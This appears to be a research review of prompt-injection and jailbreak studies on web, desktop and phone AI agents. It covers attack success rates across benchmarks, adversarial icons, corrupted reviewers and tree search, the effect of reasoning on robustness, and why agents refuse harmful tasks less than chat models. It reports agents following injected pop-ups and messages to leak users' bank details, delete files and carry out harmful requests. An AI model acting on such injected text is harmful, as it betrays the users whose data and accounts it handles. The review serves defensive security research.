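The advertisement rarely stopped the agent from completing the user's task. GPT-4o with the tree and screenshot completed 46% of tasks with the advertisement present and 45% without it. A user who saw only the result might not know that the agent had visited the attacker's site.

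The study counts the click as a success and doesn't test what the agent would do on the next page. The researchers also used their own mock advertising server, so it is unknown whether a real advertising network would accept the text.

### Visible instructions that lead to the user's files

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) examined what the agent did after clicking. In visual prompt injection (VPI), the malicious instruction is visible on the screen. It is also in the page's code, so agents that read the code instead of the screenshot can find it too.

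The benchmark has 306 cases on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. The attacker's instruction appears in a pop-up advertisement on the first three sites, in a chat message on Messenger and in an email on the email service. In about 72% of cases, the malicious task requires access to the user's computer, for example to find a document containing bank details and copy them into a form. Just over half the cases involve both leaking private information and making an unauthorised change, such as deleting a file.

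Cao and colleagues tested computer-use agents, which could open files and run commands, and browser agents, which worked only on the web. The computer-use agents were built on Anthropic's software, and the browser agents on the open framework Browser Use. Three language models read the record of each run and voted on whether the agent had attempted the malicious task and whether it had completed it. The majority vote matched human labels 98% of the time for attempts and 95% for completions.

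Each cell in the table gives the share of cases attempted, then the share completed.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC News | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6% / 4% | 18% / 12% | 1% / 0% | 54% / 51% | 46% / 45% |
| Computer use, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48% / 32% | 59% / 37% | 19% / 17% | 59% / 46% | 39% / 37% |
| Browser, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% / 100% | 100% / 98% | 100% / 97% | 23% / 17% | 42% / 37% |
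| Browser, GPT-5 | 100% / 97% | 100% / 84% | 100% / 97% | 80% / 77% | 57% / 50% |

The study's headline attack completion rates are 51% for computer-use agents and 100% for browser agents, each measured on the platform where that kind of agent did worst. The 51% comes from a small number of cases on Messenger, which accounts for only 7.5% of the benchmark, or about 23 cases, and the computer-use agents faced only some of those. The researchers ran each case three times.

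The gap between attempting and completing malicious tasks is far smaller here than in WASP. GPT-5 attempted every malicious task on the three websites with pop-ups and completed between 84% and 97% of them. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so this doesn't measure progress between o1 and GPT-5, but it does show that agents can be capable enough to complete most of what an attacker asks. Lack of capability still stopped one agent, UI-TARS, which followed the injections but couldn't complete the malicious tasks.

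Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 100% of the Amazon attacks as a browser agent but only 32% as a computer-use agent. Cao and colleagues attribute the lower rate to Anthropic's protective software, which the browser agents lacked. That may be part of the reason, but on Messenger the browser agent completed 17% and the computer-use agent 46%. The two kinds of agent also faced different malicious tasks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the software around the model.

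The user's request also affected the result. An agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the malicious task in 97% of cases when the user asked it to reply to emails, but in only 17% when the user asked for a summary of them. Replying already involves writing and sending messages, so an instruction to send something fits the task. The difference in tasks also helps explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet was so cautious on BBC News, where the user had asked only for a summary of the day's stories. It explicitly identified the attack in about two thirds of those cases, whereas both Claude models did so in less than 16% of cases on the email service.

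*RedTeamCUA* (2025) tests similar attacks without relying on language models to judge the outcome. It joins the OSWorld desktop to isolated copies of web platforms, so an agent can read a malicious instruction on a website and then carry it out in the operating system. For each scenario, a configuration file sets the injected text, where it appears, the computer's starting state and how to check afterwards whether the harm took place. A test confined to the browser would miss this kind of attack, because the website can look normal after the agent has deleted or copied a local file.

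### Reviews and comments on a phone

On a phone, an attacker may have no way to create a pop-up but can still post a review. *MIRAGE* tested this kind of attack with 1,111 altered screenshots from ten apps, including Amazon, WhatsApp and TikTok. The attacker's text appeared only where users can normally write, such as reviews, comments, posts and profiles. An image-editing model rendered the text in the app's style.

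Five vision-language models each received a screenshot and an ordinary request. An attack succeeded if the model chose the attacker's action instead of the one the user's request called for. Success rates varied more by app than by model. The models' overall rates ranged from 23.0% for the largest Qwen3-VL model tested to 30.2% for GPT-4o mini. Averaged over the five models, attacks succeeded in 43% of cases on Amazon and 20% on TikTok, where less user-written text is visible.

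Success depended most on the type of action. Text that encouraged the agent to wait, swipe or open a link succeeded in up to 88% of cases, depending on the model and the action. Success rates for redirecting the agent to a different element were mostly between 17% and 26%, and attempts to make it type text or go back succeeded even less often. An unnecessary swipe is usually harmless, so the overall rate combines trivial mistakes with potentially serious ones.

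Making the text look more authentic didn't help the attacker. In a sample of 200 altered screenshots, realism and success were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). A filter that removed the most obviously edited screenshots would therefore remove successful and unsuccessful attacks at about the same rate.

The main limitation is that each test consists of one screenshot and one action, so the results don't show whether the agent would notice its mistake at the next step or whether the attacker could lead it further. The study also lacks a success rate for the same models without an attack, so some of the apparently successful attacks may be ordinary errors. For example, if a model often swipes when it should tap, an attack that aims for a swipe will seem to work even when the model has ignored the injected text.

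### Icons that contain no instruction

The attacks described so far all rely on words. In *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) misled agents by adding harmless icons from real apps and websites to a screenshot. The icons contain no malicious text, so a filter that looks for suspicious instructions won't detect them.

To plan the attack, a vision-language model receives the screenshot, the instruction given to the agent and the position of the correct element, then proposes up to three icons and where to place them. Software finds the closest matches in a large library and pastes them in. It rejects icons that cover too much of the correct element or look too much like it, because hiding or duplicating the element would make the test trivial. The model makes three proposals in each round, and the best one becomes the starting point for the next, so icons accumulate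 over the five rounds.

Yang and colleagues used 885 screenshots and, for each model, counted only those it had handled correctly before the attack. They distinguish missing the correct element from clicking an added icon. The icons behind the results below came from a search that tested candidates on UI-TARS-1.5.

| Model | Missed the target, random icons | Missed the target, chosen icons | Clicked an added icon, chosen icons |
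|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-7B | 23.4% | 51.7% | 23.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.6% | 33.0% | 23.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 22.2% | 15.3% |

Random icons sometimes distracted a model, but it almost never clicked on them, whereas it did click on the chosen icons. This difference matters because an attacker gains little from a click that merely lands in the wrong place.

The icons also worked on models that weren't used to develop them. Icons developed on GUI-Owl made Claude Sonnet 4.6 miss the target in 21.9% of cases, almost the same rate as icons developed on UI-TARS. Exact-click pixel attacks transferred much less well between models of different designs. An icon is a visible object that every model can recognise, so its effect doesn't depend on the details of one image encoder.

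These rates count an attack as successful if the agent fails on any of up to 15 altered versions of a screenshot. After the first round of up to three versions, the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 7.0%. The attacker must also know what the agent is about to click and be able to place icons near it. A site's owner might be able to do this, but a seller with one listing couldn't. As in MIRAGE, the test stops after one action, so the study doesn't show how often an agent would recover.

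### Do agents trained on screens resist better?

*SecureWebArena* (Ying, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models against several kinds of attack in the same six web environments. Five were general-purpose models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Two were trained for agent work (Seed-1.5-VL and GLM-4.5V), and two were trained on screenshots of interfaces (UI-TARS-1.5 and Aguvis). The attacker could change the site's code and content.

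The table averages the published results for each group. It gives the share of runs in which the attacker achieved the final goal, according to the logs of the website's state.

| Type of model | Pop-up | Advertisement | Distracting elements | Instruction in page text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 95% | 61% | 31% | 34% |
| Trained for agent work | 93% | 68% | 35% | 30% |
| Trained on interfaces | 78% | 3% | 40% | 10% |

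Pop-ups remained very effective against the models of 2025. They succeeded in 97% of runs against GPT-5, while instructions in the page's text succeeded in 37%, still well above GPT-5's rate in the TRAP benchmark. A low success rate for one kind of injection therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate for another, even on the same model.

Training for agent work made no clear difference to how often attacks succeeded, and the two models trained for it differed widely. Advertisements succeeded in 93% of runs with Seed-1.5-VL and 43% with GLM-4.5V. Each figure comes from only 30 tasks, so small differences between models mean little.

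Advertisements almost never misled the two models trained on interfaces. UI-TARS had also resisted them better than the other models tested by Wang and colleagues, so the result is probably not an accident. But the two models may be less responsive to any instruction outside the main task, rather than able to recognise attacks. When Ying and colleagues added a malicious clause to the user's request, these models carried it out in only 3% of runs, compared with 40% to 63% for the other seven. They also had to choose elements by number, although UI-TARS, at least, normally gives coordinates. This could have made them less able to carry out either the user's or the attacker's instructions.

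UI-TARS and Aguvis lost their advantage when the attack used confusing visual elements instead of instructions. These attacks succeeded in 30% of runs with UI-TARS and 50% with Aguvis, the highest rate for any of the nine models. Together with the icon results, this suggests that training on interfaces may make an agent less likely to follow stray text without making it reliable at choosing between similar-looking elements.

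### Searching for a better attack

Most of these studies use fixed attacks. The researchers choose a page, a place on it and a message, then record how often the attack succeeds. A real attacker who fails can try another page or message.

*MUZZLE* (2026) automates that process. Several cooperating AI agents look for routes through a set of websites that would lead the target agent from an ordinary task to the attacker's goal. These routes can cross several pages and applications. The agents find the elements along each route where an attacker could place text, then write an injection and revise it based on how the target behaves. WASP, by comparison, uses standard message templates and starts each run by sending the agent to the page with the injection.

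Choosing where to inject text automatically matters because a site may have thousands of places where users can write, and the agent will visit only some of them. An instruction may also work in one place and fail in another, as the difference between replying to emails and summarising them shows. A fixed benchmark tests only the combinations of instruction and location that its designers thought of.

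In other studies, the gains from even limited adaptation varied. Wang and colleagues used a model to predict visitors' possible goals from a website's homepage and rewrite the advertisement to match. This raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's click rate from 38% to 64% with only the accessibility tree, and from 67% to 77% with the screenshot as well. For GPT-4o with both inputs, the rate was already 94% and hardly changed. The adaptive attacks of Huang and colleagues gained only about five points.

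### Which rates can be compared?

The table gives the lowest and highest published rates unless otherwise noted. It leaves out conditions in which researchers weakened an attack to see which parts mattered.

| Study | Models | What the attacker can do | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | GPT-4V in SeeAct | Change the site's code | Agent types a personal detail into a hidden field, in one step | Up to 70% |
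| Liao and colleagues | GPT-4V in SeeAct | Change the site's code | Agent types the user's full request into a faintly visible field, in one step | Up to 16% |
| Evtimov and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | Write a post or comment, knowing the user's request | Agent starts the attacker's task | 17–86% |
| Evtimov and colleagues | Same models | Same access | Agent completes the attacker's task | 0–17% |
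| Zhang and colleagues | Five models from 2024 | Draw a pop-up on the screen, knowing the user's request | Agent clicks the pop-up, counted by step | 86% on average |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, UI-TARS-1.5 | Place a static advertisement | Agent clicks the advertisement, counted by task | 22–96% |
| Cao and colleagues | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, computer use | Place a pop-up advertisement, or send a message or email | Agent completes the attacker's task | 0–51% |
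| Cao and colleagues | Six models, browser only | Same access | Agent completes the attacker's task | 17–100% |
| Ying and colleagues | Nine models | Change the site's code to add a pop-up | Website logs show the attacker's final goal | 77–100% |
| Ying and colleagues | Nine models | Change the site's code to add a text instruction | Website logs show the attacker's final goal | 0–47% |
| *MIRAGE* | Five models | Write a review, comment or similar text in a phone app | Model chooses the attacker's action on one screenshot | 23–30% |
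| Yang and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Add icons near the correct element | Model clicks an added icon in any of up to 15 attempts | 15% |

Comparisons are safest between models in the same study that faced the same tasks. The completion rates reported by Evtimov, Cao, Ying and their colleagues are also roughly comparable, since all three studies follow a run to its end and measure whether the attacker got the intended result. But the attacker's access differs between the studies, and a goal such as changing the ownership of a GitLab project may take more steps than uploading a file.

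The click rates from Zhang and colleagues and from Wang and colleagues come partly from the same 72 tasks, but one study calculates the rate over steps and the other over tasks. The test in which Wang and colleagues placed different messages in the same advertising space is a better guide to which kind of message works. The results for hidden fields, phone screenshots and icons each describe a single action, so they can't be ranked against completed attacks or against one another.

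## Do self-checking and search make an agent harder to attack?

Self-checking and search make an agent harder to attack only when the checking component has information the attacker hasn't corrupted. In tests by Wu and colleagues, an agent reached the attacker's goal in 31% of runs. Adding a reviewer lowered the rate to 25% when the attack didn't reach the reviewer, but raised it to 36% when it did. Many newer models check themselves by reasoning at length before they act, which has lowered attack success on some models and raised it on others.

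### Following an attack through the agent

Wu and colleagues developed the Agent Robustness Evaluation (ARE) framework to find out where in an agent an attack gets stronger or weaker. The framework represents the agent as a graph. Each component, such as the captioner or the policy model, is a node, and an arrow, called an edge, runs from one node to another when the first component's output becomes the second's input. The graph starts at the web page and ends at a finish node.

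Every edge $e$ has a weight:

$$\lambda(e) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_e}\big[\text{AdvIn}(c)\big]$$

Here $c$ is the output that passes along the edge in a particular run, such as a caption, and $p_e$ is the probability distribution over possible outputs after the attack has affected the earlier components. $\text{AdvIn}(c)$, the "adversarial influence" of $c$, is the highest attack success rate that $c$ could lead to if the attacker left all later components alone. The researchers assume that the website always responds the same way to the same action, so this value is either 1 or 0. A caption scores 1 if a policy model that followed it perfectly would reach the attacker's goal. The edge's weight is then the share of runs in which the output scores 1.

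Suppose an altered photograph corrupts 80% of captions, and the policy model follows half of the corrupted ones. The edge from the captioner to the policy model has a weight of 0.8, because a policy model that followed every corrupted caption would reach the attacker's goal in 80% of runs. The edge for the policy model's actions has a weight of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, because 40% of the actions serve the attacker. The drop from 0.8 to 0.4 measures how well the policy model resists the attack. For GPT-4o with the open captioner, the two weights were 0.92 and 0.31.

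A weight depends only on what comes before the edge, so researchers can measure it once and reuse it when they replace a later component. For example, the CLIP attack corrupted 38% of GPT-4o's own captions, which limits the harm those captions can do to any policy model that reads them. That limit doesn't apply to harm from the altered picture itself if the policy model also sees it in the screenshot, because each weight covers a single edge. The weights also reflect only the attacks the researchers tried, so a stronger attack could raise them.

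If a run doesn't use an edge, that edge's output counts as 0. For example, if a reviewer accepts 40% of first attempts, only 60% of runs include a second attempt, so the edges leading to it can't have weights above 0.6.

### Adding a reviewer or a search

Developers add reviewers and search because both usually improve an agent's success on ordinary tasks. In the "reflexion" agent that Wu and colleagues tested, the policy model attempts the whole task. A reviewer, which the researchers call an evaluator, then reads the record of the attempt and judges whether it did what the user asked. If the reviewer rejects the attempt, it writes a comment called a reflection, and the policy model tries again with the comment in its input. The agent could make at most two attempts.

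In tree search, the policy model proposes several actions at each step of a task, and a value function scores them so that the search can choose the best. The tested agent considered three actions at a time and looked one step ahead.

The researchers added both methods to the same GPT-4o agent with an open captioner. They gave each component either the true caption of the attacker's image or the false one, so they could attack the policy model and the checking component separately. The table gives the attack success rate in each case.

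| Components that received the false caption | Reviewer | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Policy model, with no checking component in the agent | 31% | 31% |
| Policy model, but not the checking component | 25% | 26% |
| Policy model and checking component | 36% | 38% |
| Checking component, but not the policy model | 8% | 8% |

With the reviewer, the attack succeeded in 25% of runs. In every 100 runs, 18 succeeded on the first attempt and 7 on the second. The false caption made 31 first attempts serve the attacker, and the reviewer accepted 18 of these and rejected the other 13. None of its reflections steered the agent towards the attacker's goal, but the policy model still had the false caption when it tried again.

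When the reviewer also had the false caption, it accepted 21 attempts that served the attacker. The other 15 of the 36 successful attacks must have come from second attempts, about twice as many as before. In 6 of the 100 runs, the reflection pointed the agent towards the attacker's goal. The reviewer also rejected more of the attempts that had not served the attacker, which gave the policy model another chance to act on the false caption. The study's introduction gives the overall relative increase as 20%, but going from 31% to 36% is an increase of about 16%.

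In the last row, the policy model had only true captions. The misled reviewer rejected some good attempts and wrote a reflection that served the attacker in 9% of runs, and the agent reached the attacker's goal in 8%. GPT-4o had followed only about a third of corrupted captions, so it may act more readily on a comment about its own work than on a caption, but there were too few runs to be sure.

The test set has only 200 tasks, so the rise from 31% to 36% is at most ten extra runs and could be partly or entirely due to chance. The tree search result points in the same direction, but it comes from the same tasks. The 8% in the last row is better evidence that a checking component gives the attacker a new way in, because no other part of the agent had false information.

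### Why exploring more actions can help the attacker

Tree search improves ordinary performance because the policy model's first choice isn't always the best. The search also considers less likely actions, and a good value function can give a better one a higher score. But if an attacker distorts those scores, the search may choose a harmful action instead.

Suppose a policy model with accurate information prefers to add blanket 21 to the basket. Its second choice is to look at another product, and its third is to add the attacker's blanket. Without search, the agent adds blanket 21. With search, the value function scores all three actions, and a false caption can make it score the attacker's blanket highest. The attack can therefore work as long as the policy model includes the attacker's action among the three.

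Considering more actions makes this more likely. If each proposal had an independent probability $p$ of serving the attacker, the probability that at least one of $k$ proposals did so would be

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.1$, this is 10% for one proposal, 27% for three and 65% for ten. Real proposals aren't independent, and the search in this test discarded duplicates, which brings in less likely actions. An accurate value function could reject the bad proposals, so a wider search isn't necessarily less safe. Wu and colleagues tested only three proposals per step, so the effect of a wider search is unknown.

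### When is a check independent?

The researchers obtained the lower rates of 25% and 26% by giving the checking component the true caption. A real agent has only the altered photograph, so a reviewer that uses the same captioner as the policy model will receive the same false caption. The rates of 36% and 38% therefore better indicate what happens when a developer simply adds a reviewer or a search to such an agent.

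How much a reviewer helps depends on whether it catches the policy model's mistakes. The share of runs in which a first attempt serves the attacker and passes review is

$$P(\text{policy model misled}) \times P(\text{reviewer accepts} \mid \text{policy model misled})$$

The reviewer accepted 18 of the 31 attempts that served the attacker (58%) when it had the true caption, and 21 of 31 (68%) when it had the false one. The shared caption therefore explains only part of the problem. The reviewer may have missed attempts even with the true caption because it was judging a record produced by a policy model that had already accepted the false one.

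A reviewer with its own captioner would be less likely to repeat the policy model's mistakes, because pictures built to mislead one captioner often fail on another. But an attacker who knows about both captioners can try to mislead both with one picture.

Another option is to show the checker only the user's request and the proposed action, not the page. It could still detect an upvote the user never asked for, and the attacker's text could not influence it directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes separate checks on incoming content and outgoing actions, though it doesn't limit the second check to the request and the action. A checker that can't see the page would struggle to catch an agent's misreading of it. If the user wants a red blanket and the agent buys a grey one that it has mistaken for red, the purchase looks like what the user asked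 for.

### Turning reasoning on and off

Current models often check their work by writing out their reasoning before each action. Developers can't turn this off on some models, including Claude Fable 5.1 when used through Anthropic's API. The reasoning draws on the same inputs as the action, including anything the attacker has put on the page. It may help the model identify that an instruction came from a product listing, but it isn't an independent source of information.

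The first results suggested that more reasoning makes models harder to attack. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that when OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini used more computation for reasoning, success rates for many kinds of attack fell towards zero, although there were important exceptions. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found that open models also generally resisted injected instructions better when they could reason for longer. In a separate test of attacks meant to extract a model's hidden instructions, QwQ-32B resisted about 60% with 100 tokens of reasoning and 80% with 16,000.

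More recent results are mixed. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) used AgentDojo, a simulated environment where agents use software tools for banking, travel, messages and office work. They replayed each run up to the point where the agent first read an injected instruction, then let it continue several times with reasoning off and on. They counted an attack as successful if the agent made a change that used the attacker's details, such as an account number, even if it didn't do everything the attacker wanted.

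| Model | Tasks | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Banking | 94% | 69% |
| Qwen3-8B | All four types | 42% | 32% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Banking and messages | 13% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Banking and messages | 62% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | Banking | 6% | 51% |

Reasoning made the two Qwen3 models safer but made Gemini and Nemotron easier to attack. Qwen3 normally uses different randomness settings when reasoning is on, so Jia and colleagues checked whether these caused the change in Qwen3-8B. Changing only the settings left its attack rate on banking tasks almost the same (60% and 59%), while turning on reasoning with the same settings lowered it from 59% to 38%.

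*Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) found that reasoning made another model, Qwen-Flash, easier to attack in nearly all the scenarios tested. On banking tasks, reasoning raised the success rate of one type of injection from 33% to 66%. The study's explanation is that reasoning helps the model carry out complicated injected tasks without making it better at recognising them as attacks.

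As in WASP, some of the apparent resistance may be a lack of ability. This could help explain Nemotron's increase from 6% to 51%, since even partial success in that test required the model to use a tool correctly. But a model that can't reach the attacker's goal without reasoning is also unlikely to be very useful to its owner, so turning reasoning off would be a poor defence.

### Reasoning in agents that use a screen

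The agents in the AgentDojo test didn't look at screens, but Anthropic has published comparisons for models that do. Its computer-use tests used Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan that refines its injections based on the model's responses. In Anthropic's own browser test, an adaptive attacker had ten attempts in each of 389 scenarios. The table shows attack success rates per attempt without additional safeguards.

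| Model | Computer use, reasoning off | Computer use, reasoning on | Browser, reasoning off | Browser, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.0% | 41.8% | 16.2% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.4% | 28.0% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 17.8% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.9% | 2.3% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.6% | 0.2% | – | – |

For the first three models, "reasoning" means Anthropic's extended thinking setting. Their results come from February 2026 and the others from September, so comparisons within each row are the most reliable.

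In computer use, reasoning more than doubled the success rate of attacks on Sonnet 4.5 but lowered it for every newer model tested. Developers may have become better at training models to use their reasoning against injections, although the tests can't separate the effect of training from other differences between the models.

The difference for Opus 5 looks very large, but the test had only 14 scenarios, with 200 attempts in each. The attacker succeeded five times with reasoning on, all in the same scenario, and about 100 times with reasoning off, across four scenarios. A different set of scenarios could produce a larger gap or a much smaller one.

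The effect also varies between types of task. In a coding test with a stronger version of Shade, reasoning lowered Sonnet 5's attack rate from 40% to 19% but raised Opus 5's from 85% to 91%. On a benchmark of tool-using agents, the probability that at least one of 100 attacks would succeed against Opus 4.6 was 14.8% without extended thinking and 21.7% with it. Anthropic couldn't examine the individual runs or explain the increase. It saw no such increase in its other injection tests of Opus 4.6.

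Some earlier published comparisons are unreliable. Anthropic reported in September that Gray Swan had found an error in previous evaluations of the Claude 5 models, where runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking. The September figures in the table use the corrected settings.

Even with the right settings, single runs can be misleading. Jia and colleagues found that, for the Qwen3, Nemotron and Llama models, two runs from the same point disagreed in 1% to 10% of cases without reasoning and in 6% to 35% with it. On travel tasks, reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's attack rate by 4.6 points, but a comparison with one run per task would have shown an increase 14% of the time.

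### Why reasoning isn't a separate reviewer

Jia and colleagues also measured how much of the outcome was already settled when the agent read the injection. If one injection always works and another never does, the outcome depends entirely on the situation. If the same injection works in some runs but not others, something that happens afterwards must also matter. They calculated the share settled at the time of reading as

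$$V = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_s[p(s)]}{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}$$

where $p(s)$ is the probability that the agent follows the injection in situation $s$ and $\bar{y}$ is the average over all situations. With two situations, $V$ is 1 if the agent always follows the injection in one and never in the other, and 0 if it follows the injection half the time in both.

For Qwen3-8B, $V$ was 0.91 without reasoning and 0.62 with it, so the situation determined less of the outcome when the model reasoned. The researchers also cut the reasoning off at different points and had the model continue several times from each point. On banking tasks, the first 30% of the reasoning accounted for 36% of the remaining variation within situations, and the first 70% accounted for 62%. Reasoning therefore helps determine whether the model follows an injection, so it can't serve as an independent review of a decision the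 model has already made.

The written reasoning doesn't always show what the model is about to do. In one banking run, the first half of the reasoning didn't mention the injected instruction or a password, but the agent still changed the user's password as the attacker wanted. It did the same in all four continuations from that point.

Attackers can also target a model's reasoning. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) found that injected text resembling the model's own reasoning could succeed where the same request written as an ordinary injection always failed. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) placed harmful text in the reasoning of open models. In the R1-Distill family, larger models were generally worse at resisting this text, although they were better at resisting attacks in the user's message. The risk is greater for models that search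 the web or run code while they reason, because the results can insert an attacker's text in the middle of the reasoning.

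## Why might an agent fail where the same model in a chat would not?

An agent might fail where the same model in a chat would not because refusal training carries over poorly to long series of pages and clicks. GPT-4o, for example, complied with 12% of harmful requests in a chat and 74% as a browser agent. In that test, the attacker was the user, and the model received the full request. A seller or advertiser controls much less of what an agent sees, and some of their attacks work less well on an agent than on a model given only the same picture.

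### The same requests in a chat and in a browser

The GPT-4o figures come from *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025), which introduced BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful tasks for browser agents, each with a chat counterpart. In one pair, the chat model is asked to write an email persuading someone to share their social security number, and the agent is asked to write that email to a particular address. Of the tasks, 47 involve spreading harmful text and 53 involve harmful actions, such as guessing a password over and over or clicking an advertisement to defraud the advertiser.

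Most tasks took place on imitation websites. GPT-4o judged most results from what the agent had typed or done, but for ten tasks, software counted actions such as login attempts. A run counted against the agent if the agent attempted the harmful task, whether or not it succeeded. The researchers first gave each agent ten harmless tasks to check that it could operate the browser.

| Model in the agent | Plain request | Request rewritten by people | Any of five attempts |
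|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25% | 65% | 74% |
| o1-mini | 24% | 84% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22% | 70% | 75% |
| o1-preview | 13% | 63% | 66% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 11% | 40% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10% | 73% | 75% |

The second column includes tasks on which the plain request had already worked. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports GPT-4o's 12%, 74% and 100% correctly, but the 100% shouldn't be compared with the 12%. The 100% counts tasks on which the plain request or any of four jailbreak methods worked, while the 12% is the chat figure for plain requests only. GPT-4o is also an extreme case, since six of the eight agents attempted a quarter or less of the plain requests. Kumar and colleagues saw the smallest gaps between chat and agent for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1.

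Kumar and colleagues tested two simple explanations. Agents usually read far more text than chatbots do, so they put a Wikipedia page's code, about 25,000 tokens long, before each chat request. This made only Gemini more compliant. They also gave the models imitation tools, such as one for sending email, along with the agent versions of the requests. The models resisted about as well as they had in the chat, so neither the tools nor the more detailed wording explains the gap. Kumar and colleagues suspect that refusal training includes too few long sequences of pages and actions, but they couldn't test this without access to the training data.

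Their logs suggest that an agent can also fail because it has to keep refusing. Asked to register a TikTok account with false details, an agent built on o1-mini apologised and declined three times, then started filling in the name. In a chat, a refusal ends the matter unless the user tries again, but in these runs the loop continued after the apology, so the model had to refuse at every step to avoid starting the task.

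### Adding an agent's parts one at a time

In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of an agent that cause the difference. They tested GPT-4o on ten BrowserART requests, adding the parts of the OpenHands agent software, which Kumar and colleagues had also used. They ran each request three times in each set-up, and people judged the outcomes. A "clear denial" means the model refused and stopped.

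| Set-up | Clear denials | Harmful plans | Harmful tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 30 of 30 | 0 | – |
| User's goal also in the system prompt | 28 of 30 | 2 | – |
| Actions chosen step by step | 22 of 30 | 8 | – |
| History of pages and actions (complete agent) | 16 of 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Complete agent on real websites | 3 of 30 | 9 | 1 |

Each of the first four rows keeps the parts added in the rows above it. The system prompt contains standing instructions that a developer normally writes. Agent software often repeats the user's goal there so that the model doesn't lose track of it. Chiang and colleagues think this placement weakens refusals because models rarely see a user's request there during safety training.

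There is strong evidence that the complete agent differs from the model alone, but only weak evidence for the differences between neighbouring rows. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if a change had no effect. If the 30 trials are treated as independent, that probability is about 49% for the goal in the system prompt, 8% for step-by-step actions and 18% for the history. For the complete agent against the model alone, it is about 0.002%. Repeats of one request aren't independent, so these figures overstate the evidence. Still, each request ran only three times, so the agent's 14 failures to refuse must involve at least five of the ten requests.

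The parts also affect one another. When the goal wasn't in the system prompt, step-by-step actions reversed none of the 30 refusals, so the table doesn't show a fixed share of the failures for each part. The rates may not apply to plain requests, because the examples Chiang and colleagues print put a jailbreak preamble before the harmful request.

OpenHands also uses a language model to rephrase the user's goal. In one case, the rephrasing turned a request for an email asking for someone's social security number into a harmless request to summarise what the email website could do. Without rephrasing, clear denials rose from 16 to 20, but the agent still completed ten harmful tasks.

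The agent refused far less often on real websites than on imitation ones, and also did far less harm. The higher refusal rate on imitation sites goes against Chiang and colleagues' suspicion that agents behave worse there because they recognise the sites as fake, though the agent's reasoning did sometimes mention a mock-up. Real pages were harder to use, and the agent often ran into errors. It would apologise, fail to log in, then change its plan and carry on. Real websites would therefore look more dangerous in a study that counted only refusals, and safer in one that counted only completed harm.

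These results don't cover vision, because the agents in both studies read the accessibility tree and received no screenshots. Kumar and colleagues tried SeeAct, which uses screenshots, but left it out because it couldn't complete all the harmless tasks.

### The format of tool descriptions

The strongest evidence that refusals depend on the form of the input comes from small open models. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of harmful requests in a chat format and 3% of the same requests in an agent format.

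To find out why, they measured the model's internal activity. They averaged its internal states over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a "refusal direction" $r$. A new request with internal state $h$ then gets the score

$$s = \frac{h \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

which is high when the state resembles those that harmful requests produce. The researchers used 400 harmful requests and a minimally edited harmless version of each, with 70% of the pairs for finding the direction and the rest for testing it. The table gives the probability that a harmful request scores higher than a harmless one, which would be 0.5 if the score were useless and 1 if it were perfect.

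| Input | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Chat lengthened to match the agent's input | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |
| Role description added | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| Instructions for using tools added | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| Tool descriptions added (complete agent) | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Complete agent, tools described in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
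| Complete agent, tools described in meaningless words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

The tool descriptions caused most of the loss of separation, and their format mattered more than their meaning. Developers usually write them in JSON, a notation with brackets and labelled fields. Rewriting the descriptions as plain text restored much of the separation, but keeping the JSON and replacing the words with nonsense restored little or none. Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use teaches a model to associate this notation with taking action. When they altered Llama's internal state to counteract the effect of the JSON, the model refused more, which is evidence that the format helps cause the behaviour.

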